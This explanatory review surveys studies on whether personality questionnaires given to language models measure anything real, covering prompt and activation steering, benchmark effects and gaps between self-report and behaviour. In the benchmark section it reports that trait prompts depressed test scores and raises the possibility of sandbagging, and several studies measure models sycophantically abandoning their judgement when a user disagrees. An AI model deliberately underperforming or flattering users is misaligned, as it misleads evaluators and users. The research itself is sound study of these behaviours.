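A rank correlation ignores how far the scores move, so a model whose score rose from 2.8 to 3.2 in nine small steps would also have a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also compared the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can differ by at most 4 points. The gap averaged 3.67 points in Flan-PaLM 540B and was at least 3 in GPT-4o and Llama 2-Chat 70B. In the smallest models it was about 2 at most, and in Mistral 7B Instruct it was only 0.78. The smallest models' scores mostly rose and fell as requested but did not get near the ends of the scale.

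Prompting for one trait left the others mostly unchanged in the 62-billion-parameter model that the paper illustrates, though conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat. Setting all five traits at once, each to extremely high or extremely low, was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only agreeableness, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five traits. Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted by at least 2.5 points on average.

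### From steerability to validity

Serapio-García and colleagues count the shaping results as "further markers of construct validity". Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The score moves when someone tells the model to change.
2. Telling the model to change changes its trait.
3. So the score tracks the trait.

If a thermometer's reading rises when someone puts a pan of water on a flame, the thermometer probably responds to temperature, because we know from other evidence that flames heat water. The shaping experiments show in great detail that prompts change a language model's questionnaire scores. To infer that the scores measure personality, we also need independent evidence that the prompts change the model's personality. The questionnaire scores can't provide that evidence, because their validity is what we are trying to establish.

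A hypothetical short program can only read a trait and a level from 1 to 9 in the prompt, then fill in the questionnaire to match using the published scoring key. Level 1 means a score of 1, level 9 a score of 5, and each level adds half a point. For level 7 of agreeableness the score should be 4, so the program answers 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones. It answers 3 to every item about a trait the prompt doesn't mention.

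This program is more steerable than any of the twelve models. Its rank correlation is 1 and its extremes are 4 points apart. Across the nine levels, its Cronbach's alpha is close to 1, its BFI and IPIP-NEO scores agree, and its scores for different traits are uncorrelated. But the program cannot flatter a user, lose its temper, share credit or do anything else that could show agreeableness. Its score changes as instructed, but it has no trait for the score to measure. The second premise is therefore false of this program, and no questionnaire result would have shown that.

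Even if the second premise were true, it would not show that the score tracks the trait. For that, the change in the trait must cause the change in the score. An instruction might instead make a model kinder to users and separately change how it answers questionnaires.

The instruction that changes a chat model's ratings stays in the prompt while the model does other things, and nobody gave the model a table that matches adjectives to items, as they might for a form-filling program. It is therefore reasonable to expect some change in behaviour, but only observing the behaviour can show what changes and by how much.

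The inputs and outputs in Cho and Cheong's experiment are close to those of the imagined program. The researchers set one trait to values from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, held the other four at 50, and gave three open models the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. Correlations between the requested number and the resulting score were mostly above 0.85, so the models can turn a number into matching answers, as the imagined program can.

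### Shared wording

"Talkative" is one of the adjectives for high extraversion, and the BFI contains the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A model whose prompt describes it as extremely talkative can rate this item 5 by reading comprehension alone. Other items often need only a short inference. For example, Fitz and colleagues' model has to rate the item "I get chores done right away" after being described as "extremely lazy" and "extremely negligent".

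One of Cho and Cheong's results suggests that this overlap matters. In Llama 3 8B, the requested level of openness correlated with the BFI score at 0.49 when the prompt described the trait in general terms. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the prompt described the trait's facets, which personality questionnaires also ask about. The comparison is not conclusive, because the longer prompt may have been a clearer instruction.

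Some overlap between the steering prompt and the questionnaire items is unavoidable, because a trait is a group of related descriptions and any prompt for extraversion has to use a few of them. A stricter test would steer the model with adjectives from some facets of a trait and score only the items from the other facets.

Activation steering adds no words that the model could match to an item, but overlap with the questionnaire can enter earlier, when the steering directions are derived. Frising and Balcells derived their directions from prompts that contained the model's own explanations of its questionnaire answers, and five of the ten statements in their test came from that questionnaire.

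### Posts and dialogues

The most direct evidence that steering changes behaviour as well as questionnaire scores comes from a writing task. Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media updates as each of the 2,250 shaped profiles, then used a separate program to rate personality from the text. The average rank correlation between these ratings and the requested trait levels ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across models. The ratings also correlated with the profiles' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people.

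The form-filling program could not produce these updates. But the comparison with people favours the models, because a wider spread of trait levels raises correlations. The profiles were spread across nine levels up to both extremes, whereas most people are near the middle of each trait.

The prompt may also account for the whole link between score and text. Suppose the requested level correlates at 0.90 with the questionnaire score and at 0.75 with the rated text, and nothing else connects score and text. The score and text will then correlate at 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68. To show that the score helps predict the text beyond what the prompt already predicts, a researcher would have to compare profiles with the same requested level and check whether differences in score still go with differences in the text.

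When prompted to show extremely high neuroticism, Flan-PaLM 540B wrote social media updates that frequently used words such as "depressed", "nervous" and "stressed". A model can write this way by elaborating on a prompt that describes it as extremely anxious.

Even in writing, the effect of a trait prompt depends on the trait and on the role the model is playing. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, with or without an instruction to be high in one trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality conveyed by GPT-5.2's lines. In the English conversations without a set style, the trait instruction accounted for about 93% of the variance in rated neuroticism but only 5% in agreeableness. For openness, the instruction accounted for 25% of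 the variance and the role for 42%. As a salesperson, GPT-5.2 sounded much the same whichever trait it was told to be high in, except when that trait was neuroticism.

Nagao and colleagues used language models as raters and did not check their ratings against those of human judges. They also instructed the models to show only high levels of each trait. An already polite assistant has little room to sound more agreeable, which may be why that instruction had so little effect.

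### Gambles

Choices between sums of money are further from the wording of a personality prompt. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, used the same adjective method on GPT-4o and asked for the smallest sure amount it would accept in place of a gamble. From the answers they estimated a value function:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

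If α is 1, the model is neutral toward risky gains. If α is below 1, it tends to choose the safer option. Ignoring the theory's adjustment of probabilities, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $50 at α = 1, about $46 at α = 0.9 and about $53 at α = 1.1. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains. Without a persona, GPT-4o was close to neutral in all of these respects.

The table gives the correlations between the requested trait level and two of the estimates.

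| Trait | Risk-taking for gains (α) | Weight on losses (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63 | −0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| Neuroticism | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.37 |

Openness is also the trait most closely tied to risk-taking in people, and adjectives such as "creative" and "curious" don't refer to money. This is some of the better evidence that steering a trait can change behaviour that the prompt doesn't describe. The match with people doesn't hold for every trait in the table. Agreeable people tend to take fewer risks, but higher agreeableness made GPT-4o less averse to losses.

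GPT-4o also never became risk-seeking for gains at any level of any trait. Changing its openness only made it more or less cautious. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, more openness went with less risk-taking for gains, the reverse of the human pattern, so a developer who relied on that pattern would have steered the model the wrong way.

### Benchmark scores

Fitz and colleagues placed trait descriptions before standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge, truthfulness and moral judgement. The descriptions moved questionnaire scores toward 1, 3 or 5 as requested. Describing low conscientiousness also lowered the three main models' scores on safety-related tests by 20 to 40 percentage points, and substantially lowered their scores on general knowledge. Describing high extraversion lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

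Behaviour clearly changed here, but a prompt that describes the model as extremely careless and negligent can also work as an instruction to answer carelessly. One of the "safety" tests, WMDP, measures knowledge useful for building weapons, so a lower score means the model gave worse answers, not that it became more dangerous. The researchers raise the possibility of sandbagging, or performing below one's ability.

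Prompting for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism together lowered accuracy on everyday moral questions by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, but lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions by less than 3 points. This result is harder to attribute to general carelessness, which would have lowered both. The models may instead have answered the moral questions as an unpleasant character would, which is closer to the expected effect of a change in trait.

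In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered personality by changing activations instead of using personality prompts. They identified neurons that were more active in text expressing each end of a trait, then boosted those for one end and suppressed those for the other. They tested small open models this way on six benchmarks. In 14 of 19 comparisons between the high and low ends of a trait, benchmark scores differed in the direction that human research predicts. For example, models scored higher when steered toward high openness than toward low openness.

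A fair coin tossed 19 times lands heads 14 or more times about 3% of the time, and these comparisons are weaker evidence than independent tosses because they share models and benchmarks. The reported breakdown also doesn't fit the total. It lists openness as matching on seven of eight benchmarks, but the study used six.

A larger problem is that steering toward either end of a trait moved some scores in the same direction. In the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten interventions raised scores on an instruction-following test, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average, and all ten lowered scores on BBH, a reasoning test. If steering toward introversion and steering toward extraversion both impair reasoning, the likely cause is the disturbance to the activations. The human-like differences could then arise because some interventions do more damage than others. On average, the socially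 desirable end of every trait scored higher, and a single general difference in damage could explain this without five separate traits.

### Personas that barely change choices

Han and colleagues tested whether models' choices change when their questionnaire scores do. They gave twelve instruction-tuned models an agreeable persona, using three established ways of writing persona prompts, and measured sycophancy with moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. Each model answered a dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and switching to the user's side counted as sycophantic. In a separate experiment, they gave models a persona high in self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals, and then had them play a card game in which turning over more cards risks a larger loss.

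The researchers then tested how well each measure predicted whether the prompt had included the persona. A one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the persona's wording. For sycophancy, the multiplier was between 0.95 and 1.38, where 1 means no relation. For self-reported self-regulation, it was about 9 to 18, while risk-taking in the card game had no significant relation to the persona.

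The agreeable persona had little effect on sycophancy, although the relation was statistically significant with at least one wording of the prompt. A small effect would not be surprising in people either, because correlations between a broad trait and one specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. At that strength, someone two standard deviations above average in agreeableness would be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in the behaviour. The experiment shows most clearly that a large shift in questionnaire scores can mislead readers into expecting a large change in behaviour.

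The self-reports did not change in a very human way either. The self-regulation persona was more strongly associated with conscientiousness scores than with self-regulation scores, and the coefficients for agreeableness and openness were negative. When Han and colleagues tested the six smaller models without a persona, higher self-regulation scores went with higher scores on all three of these traits. The negative coefficients do not necessarily mean that agreeableness and openness scores fell, because all six scores went into one regression. But the pattern looks more like a response to particular words than a change in one trait along with the traits that usually accompany it.

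Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried 30 varied character descriptions on eleven models, including some from the earlier experiment. They asked each model what it intended to do in a particular task and observed the task in a separate conversation. In 75% of the combinations of model and task, the characters made self-reports agree better between conversations than varying only the temperature, random seed and system prompt did. The link between self-reports and behaviour did not improve in the same way. The correlation rose from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models without a positive link gained one, and the link weakened in the two that had one, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B.

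These characters differed in occupation, background and personality but were not chosen to be more or less sycophantic, so the result provides little evidence about how far a targeted prompt can push behaviour. It does show that a persona can make self-reports more consistent without making them more informative.

Training may change a model's behaviour more than prompting does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who report that training language models to be warm, a trait close to agreeableness, can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Han's group could hardly change sycophancy with a persona. The two studies used different models and tests, so the method of steering is only one possible reason for the difference.

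### Writing style, test performance and choices

Across these experiments, writing style changed most readily to match the requested trait. Test performance fell sharply under some descriptions but improved only modestly under others. Raising conscientiousness added 3.5 to 6.9 points on questions about duties in two of the models Fitz and colleagues tested and slightly lowered the score of another. It makes sense that performance fell more than it rose, since a prompt can suppress knowledge a model has but cannot add knowledge it lacks. The models' choices changed least, and sometimes changed in the wrong direction.

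One plausible reason is that some prompts describe the tested behaviour more directly than others. An anxious character writes anxious posts and a careless one gives careless answers, but "extremely cooperative" does not specify whether the character would abandon a moral judgement when a user disagrees. The model has to infer this, and its assistant training may already favour one response.

The ordering is tentative because the experiments used different models, prompts and measures. It may also reflect which traits were tested. Agreeableness, which Han and colleagues used to steer sycophancy, responded least to prompting in GPT-5.2's conversations, while neuroticism responded most. Choices may be harder to steer than style, or agreeableness may be harder to steer than other traits in a model already trained to be pleasant. Testing a neurotic persona on choices that depend on anxiety would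 help separate these explanations.

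## Whether scores predict behaviour

Researchers test prediction by checking whether respondents who score differently also act differently, without changing the scores as they would in a steering experiment. Correlations between scores and behaviour are often low in people too, so the results for models should be compared with human results.

### How well questionnaires predict what people do

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that a questionnaire trait rarely correlates above 0.30 with a measure of behaviour. Many psychologists took this as a challenge to the whole idea of traits. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that behaviour on a single occasion is an unreliable measure. Sleep, company and much else affect what someone does on one day, but their effects average out over many days.

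Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, examined the responses of 42 people on 3,512 occasions and found that single responses were inconsistent but each person's averages were stable.

A formula shows how much averaging can help. Suppose a trait score correlates at r₁ with a single act, and single acts that express the trait correlate at c with each other. The trait score's correlation with the average of n acts is then

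r_n = r₁ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

If r₁ is 0.20 and c is 0.15, the correlation rises to 0.35 for five acts and 0.46 for twenty. It can't exceed 0.52 however many acts the researcher observes. In studies that asked people several times a day what they were doing, questionnaire traits had similar correlations with average behaviour, from 0.42 to 0.56. Relying on people's descriptions of their own behaviour probably raised these correlations.

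Life outcomes also reflect many separate acts. In 2007 Brent Roberts and colleagues reviewed long-term studies and found that personality traits predict early death, divorce and success at work about as well as social class and cognitive ability do. Individual correlations are small for all these predictors.

People's results on laboratory tasks often don't match their questionnaire scores. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk-taking and found a substantial gap between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, according to *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*. One reason is that people's results on the tasks change a lot from one session to the next. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and reports considerably lower stability for behavioural tasks than for self-reports.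 *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that a general factor, representing what the 39 measures had in common, had a retest reliability of 0.85 over six months in 109 people, higher than that of the behavioural tasks.

A correlation of 0.20 with a single act is ordinary for a valid human questionnaire, as is 0.40 or 0.50 with behaviour averaged over many situations. Running a model through the same task hundreds of times only averages out the randomness of sampling, because every run puts the model in the same situation.

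### Runs of the same model

Han and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predicted behaviour in the twelve instruction-tuned models from their study, which ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models, this time without personas, answered the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire and completed tasks that gave five measures of behaviour. The last column of the table shows one of the links the researchers expected for each measure.

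| Behaviour | What the model does | Expected from human research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Says how many of 32 cards it would turn over, when some of them lose points | More in extraverts |
| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Less in open people |
| Overconfidence | Answers factual questions and states its confidence | More in extraverts |
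| Inconsistent confidence | Rates its confidence again when shown its answer | Less in people with high self-regulation |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma again after a user disagrees | More in agreeable people |

Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. For each model and task, the researchers regressed behaviour on the self-reported traits across the 27 runs and checked whether each coefficient had the sign that human research would suggest. About 24% of the coefficients were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected sign, close to the 50% that random signs would give.

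The 24% rate of significant results is not low by human standards. If 27 people took a questionnaire and one of these tasks, and the true correlation was 0.20, the result would be significant only about 17% of the time, but nearly all significant results would have the right sign. It is therefore surprising that only 52% of the models' significant results had the right sign.

A simpler explanation for that figure than a gap between words and actions is that 27 runs of one model don't differ in personality the way 27 people do. One system prompt was empty, and the other two were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions", which would do little to change a model's personality. The regressions also gave each system prompt and each temperature its own baseline, which removes most of the differences those settings make and leaves mainly chance variation between repeats. If a model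 happens to rate itself as slightly more agreeable in one conversation, there is no reason to expect it to be more sycophantic in a separate one.

The self-reports have so little reliable variation that they can hardly correlate with anything. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the variation further, and in their breakdown by model they marked some traits as varying too little to analyse. This design would probably produce a result near 50% even if models with higher self-reported agreeableness were reliably more sycophantic than the others.

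When runs were pooled across models, higher agreeableness scores went with more sycophancy among the six large models, as would be expected in people, but with less among the six small ones. Both results were statistically significant, but six models of each size are too few to tell whether size is the reason for the difference.

Agreement with the human pattern was also higher in some large models. Counting all coefficients, significant or not, 64% had the expected sign in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3 235B, compared with 43% to 50% in the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the interval for Qwen3 235B excluded 50%. These models are several generations old, so current models might agree with the human pattern more often.

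Han and colleagues (ICML 2026) conclude that models' descriptions of themselves do not reliably predict their behaviour. Their regressions support a narrower conclusion, that small changes in a model's self-report from run to run do not predict how it will act in another run.

### Differences between 25 models

Comparing different models avoids this problem, because they differ in their training and not just by chance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras, compares 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

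He wrote his own items instead of using a human questionnaire. They described things that chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and he gave each item to each model 30 times. A factor analysis sorted 100 of the items into five scales. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, deference means staying in scope and withholding judgement, and guardedness means being cautious with ambiguous requests. Boldness covers original and opinionated answers, and verbosity covers disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every scale.

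Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and people's ratings | Judges' and people's ratings | Reliability of people's ratings | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
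| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | | |

The last column gives the highest correlation between self-report and people's ratings that their reliabilities allow. For guardedness, the self-reports had a reliability of 0.975 and the ratings 0.62, so the limit is √(0.975 × 0.62), or 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report scores, for example, were slightly less guarded than the average model's, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average for guardedness.

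Dividing each observed correlation by its limit estimates the correlation that perfectly reliable measurements would give. The results are 0.26, −0.18, −0.18, 0.14 and 0.71, which average 0.15. Human questionnaires predict behaviour over many situations much better than this, even without the correction.

Each single figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models, some from the same developer. Even the best result, for verbosity, could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average across the five scales is more informative, because its interval of −0.07 to 0.18 is too low for a moderate relationship.

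Self-reports also predicted ratings best for verbosity when Contreras compared the models within each prompt. Models with higher self-reported verbosity got higher verbosity ratings on 13 of the 20 prompts, with an average correlation of 0.22. But the self-reports barely predicted how many words the models wrote (0.12). This is less surprising given that the scale mostly covers disclaimers and offers of further help, but the correlation with the number of disclaimers was also only 0.26, and with the number of offers to continue it was 0.35.

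Model judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the models' self-reports, while people's ratings correlated at 0.18. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that the responsiveness scale works. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the judges' agreement with the self-reports. The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but would not be after correcting for testing five scales.

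### Letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested attitudes narrower than personality traits. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They then compared the scores with behaviour in tasks that users might really request, for the 16 models that could follow the task instructions.

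| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour that should go with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Using gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to the same US city | Sending white users to better-off neighbourhoods |
| Moral values | Advise on dilemmas, such as whether to follow a boss's decision | Advice that upholds the value, such as respect for authority |

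Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at 0.47. But no questionnaire had more than a weak positive correlation with the matching behaviour, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative. With 16 models, any correlation between about −0.50 and 0.50 could be due to chance, so the weaker results are little evidence of whether the true correlation is positive or negative.

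Random error in the tasks is an unlikely cause. Each model did every task with five random seeds, and Jung and colleagues published the averages and standard deviations. Comparing the spread between models with the spread between seeds gives a reliability of about 0.83 for the letter scores and 0.99 for the neighbourhood scores. These estimates only cover repeats of the same prompts, and other letters or cities might rank the models differently.

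What the scores measure is less certain. For the letters, the researchers counted words from five lists, including one of "communal" words such as "warm" and "caring". The published communal list also contains "her" and "him" but not "his", so pronouns alone will tend to make a letter about a woman look more communal than the same letter about a man. The communal words make up only a fifth of the sexism score, but the models' scores were close together, between 1.42 and 1.75, so even a small bias could affect how the models compare.

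Model size may confound the results of the neighbourhood task. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users grew steadily with size, from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had almost no gap, perhaps because a model that small has too little information about the neighbourhoods to sort people into them. Larger models probably have more information about cities and are also better at identifying which answers to a racism questionnaire are acceptable. Greater size could therefore widen the gap and lower the questionnaire score, producing a negative correlation even if neither depends on anything like an attitude.

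Whatever the cause, a low racism score did not mean that a model treated Black and white users alike, and someone who chose a model by that score could have picked one of the more biased models.

### Items that reveal their trait

A questionnaire that fails to rank models correctly could still give an accurate profile of each one, for instance by showing that a model is more agreeable than conscientious. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested such profiles in eight open models.

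They used 104 queries from chat logs, Reddit and an advice column, each with five prepared replies. In an earlier project, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and had also answered questionnaires. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to find it similar to their thinking. Song and colleagues then calculated how probable each model found each reply:

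score(trait) = average of log P(reply | query)

The average covers the replies associated with the trait and gives every query equal weight. The researchers did the same for ten values, such as benevolence and power, and compared the results with scores from two questionnaires on values. For each model, they ranked the traits and the values by questionnaire score and by reply probability, then calculated rank correlations between the rankings.

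| Rankings compared | Big Five | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.11 | 0.28 |

These are averages over the eight models. With only five traits to rank, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.5. The individual results for the 44-item BFI ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, so any one model's result is almost uninformative. The averages are more dependable, and they show that the two questionnaires clearly correlated more strongly with each other than with the replies.

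Reply length also affects the scores. If a model gives every token in a reply a probability of 0.5, the log probability is −35 for 50 tokens and −69 for 100. A trait that people associate with long replies will therefore rank low in every model. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log probability per token, and the difference between the two kinds of agreement remained.

The researchers also checked whether the replies relate to questionnaire scores in people. They estimated the traits of each reply using data from four-fifths of the raters, then tested those estimates on the remaining fifth. These raters found replies more similar to their own thinking when the replies matched their questionnaire profiles. This makes it harder to blame the replies for any mismatch found in models. It is not a full human standard, though, because a similarity rating is also a self-report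 and doesn't show what these people would have written.

Song and colleagues think that questionnaires give neat profiles partly because the items reveal what they measure. The word "forgiving" in a BFI item clearly indicates agreeableness. A query about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend can also relate to agreeableness, but its wording doesn't make this obvious. They asked seven of the models whether each item measured each trait or value, and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every match and raises no false alarms. The average was 0.83 for the BFI and 0.09 for the queries with their replies.

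People, like models, can usually tell which trait an item measures. But people can also answer from memory of their own behaviour, so two people who both recognise an agreeableness item can honestly give different answers. The problem with models is that they can answer consistently just by recognising the trait, whether or not their behaviour matches their answers.

To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide the trait. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured what share of the variation in a model's item scores depended on the trait each item measured. For the BFI, this share fell from 49% to 24% on average, with declines in all eight models. For the longer values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, with declines in five of the eight models. Agreement with the reply rankings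 improved on average for both questionnaires.

Recognisable wording therefore seems to account for a good part of the consistency on the BFI. However, the rewritten items are also more specific, so people's answers might become less consistent too. For example, someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation.

### Why the scores predict so little

Human traits may be the wrong ones for describing models. Chat models might differ in how readily they refuse or how much they hedge, but not much in sociability or anxiety. Contreras's study is the best test of this explanation, because his scales came from model behaviour and none of their correlations with the Big Five remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The scales still hardly predicted people's ratings. The racism result of Jung and colleagues is also hard to explain this way, since a model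 can treat two groups of users unequally without having any human trait. Replacing the human traits doesn't seem to be enough to make scores predict behaviour. However, both studies asked about general tendencies and attitudes, and a question about one particular behaviour might do better.

Response bias is another possible cause. As calculated earlier, it could make up about 70% of the systematic variance between models on the BFI's openness scale. A true correlation of 0.50 between openness and behaviour would then appear as 0.50 × √0.30, or 0.27. But response bias explains the results of Han and colleagues poorly, because a steady bias hardly changes between runs of the same model.

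It doesn't fit Contreras's results either. On his scales, the average difference between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was at most 0.22 points. Boldness and verbosity have few reverse-keyed items, so bias should affect them most, yet verbosity predicted behaviour best. Scoring errors can matter more than bias. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras had not flipped the reverse-keyed items, and guardedness appeared to correlate positively with behaviour. The correlation disappeared when he corrected the scores.

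Social desirability could explain more of Song and colleagues' results. In most of their models' questionnaire profiles, agreeableness ranks near the top and neuroticism near the bottom. If every model's scores are skewed towards socially desirable traits in this way, the skew changes the ranking of traits within each model but may not change the ranking of models on any one trait.

Weak behavioural tasks are a serious problem in Han and colleagues' experiment. The prompt for their card game gives the number of good and bad cards and the points for each, and includes an instruction to maximise the total. A model that is good at arithmetic can calculate the best number of cards to choose, so its taste for risk would have little effect on its choice. Laboratory tasks for people have the same problem to some extent, but people usually have less time and patience for the calculation.

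Contreras's ratings were reliable enough to detect at least a moderate relationship, as the limits in the table show. The main weakness of his study is the choice of prompts. Only four of the 20 were meant to bring out any one quality, and a request that gives no reason for caution can't reveal much about guardedness. When he used just the four prompts for guardedness, the correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.35, though the interval of −0.05 to 0.62 still includes zero. The same restriction turned the correlation for responsiveness negative. He treats both results as ideas for further testing. A larger set of prompts aimed at caution could show that the questionnaire predicts guardedness better than the overall correlation suggests.

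The remaining explanation is that models learn to describe themselves separately from learning to act. Some of the text and rewarded replies used to train a chat model concern what the assistant is like, but most concern users' requests. Ordinary training has no step that compares the two kinds. A person who rates "I am talkative" can recall past conversations, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier replies.

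The most direct evidence comes from Song and colleagues' study of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning raised the questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the matching reply scores rose in only seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the reply profiles in much the same way in all four pairs (average similarity 0.78, where 1 means the same direction of change), but within each pair these changes had almost no relation to the changes in the questionnaire (−0.10).

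After instruction tuning, the value an item belonged to explained 61% of the variation in scores on the original questionnaire, up from 42%. Tuning did not change this share for the rewritten items. Instruction tuning may therefore teach models to respond to recognisable descriptions of values without making them act on those values more consistently. However, the sample was only four pairs, and the BFI did not show the same pattern.

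Contreras found that even two forms of self-report can disagree. His questionnaire included both rated statements and items that describe a situation and offer four courses of action. The two kinds of item were meant to measure the same qualities, but the models' rankings on them were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If a model had one stable picture of itself, both kinds should have reflected it. However, the scenario items may be poor measures, since the study did not compare them with behaviour.

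Separate learning fits more of the evidence than the other explanations, but no one has tested it by changing one kind of training and holding the other fixed. It also has to explain why some scales predicted behaviour better than others. Contreras suggests that training makes models call themselves careful however cautious they are, whereas nobody has much reason to teach them a particular view of their own disclaimers. That could explain why verbosity scores predicted behaviour better than guardedness scores. But the models did not all call themselves careful. Their guardedness scores ranged from 2.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash, and these large differences did not match those that people saw.

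## Conditions under which self-report tracks behaviour

The questionnaires that failed to predict behaviour mostly contained questions about general tendencies. In people, a question about a specific act usually predicts that act better than a general question does, and some experiments have found the same in language models.

### Questions that name the act

Under the specificity principle, a question predicts an act better the more closely it names that act. If a company wants to know whether an employee will give blood at the office on Monday, asking whether she intends to give blood on Monday should work better than asking how generous she is. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein specify an act by its target, action, context and time.

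A question about generosity doesn't capture factors specific to giving blood on Monday, such as a fear of needles or a meeting that day. A person who says whether they intend to give blood then has already taken these into account.

In Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior (1991), a person's intention leads to the act. Her intention to give blood, for example, depends on attitude (whether she thinks it is worthwhile), perceived norm (whether she feels that others expect it) and perceived control (whether she thinks she can do it). Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2001 review of human studies in which these three correlated with intention at 0.49, 0.34 and 0.43, and intention correlated with behaviour at about 0.47. Intention therefore accounted for about 22% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 4% for a broad trait that correlates with a single act at 0.20.

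### Intentions and actions in one conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues wrote 13 items for each of four tasks and gave them to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each item names a strategy, and most also name the task. One item begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then mentions the card game and its 20 rounds. In other runs, the items named a rival strategy. Each model rated the items from 1 to 7 and did the task either in the same conversation or in a new one. No prompt included an instruction to act on the ratings.

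The table gives the average within-model correlation between ratings and how closely behaviour matched the strategy in the items. The ratings measure attitude in the confidence task and intention in the other tasks.

| Behaviour | Strategies named in the items | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers ("honesty") | Calibrated confidence, or stable confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
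| Sycophancy | Independent judgement, or deferring when uncertain | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | Avoiding losses, or seeking gains | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Unbiased sorting, or fast intuitive sorting | −0.59 | −0.66 |

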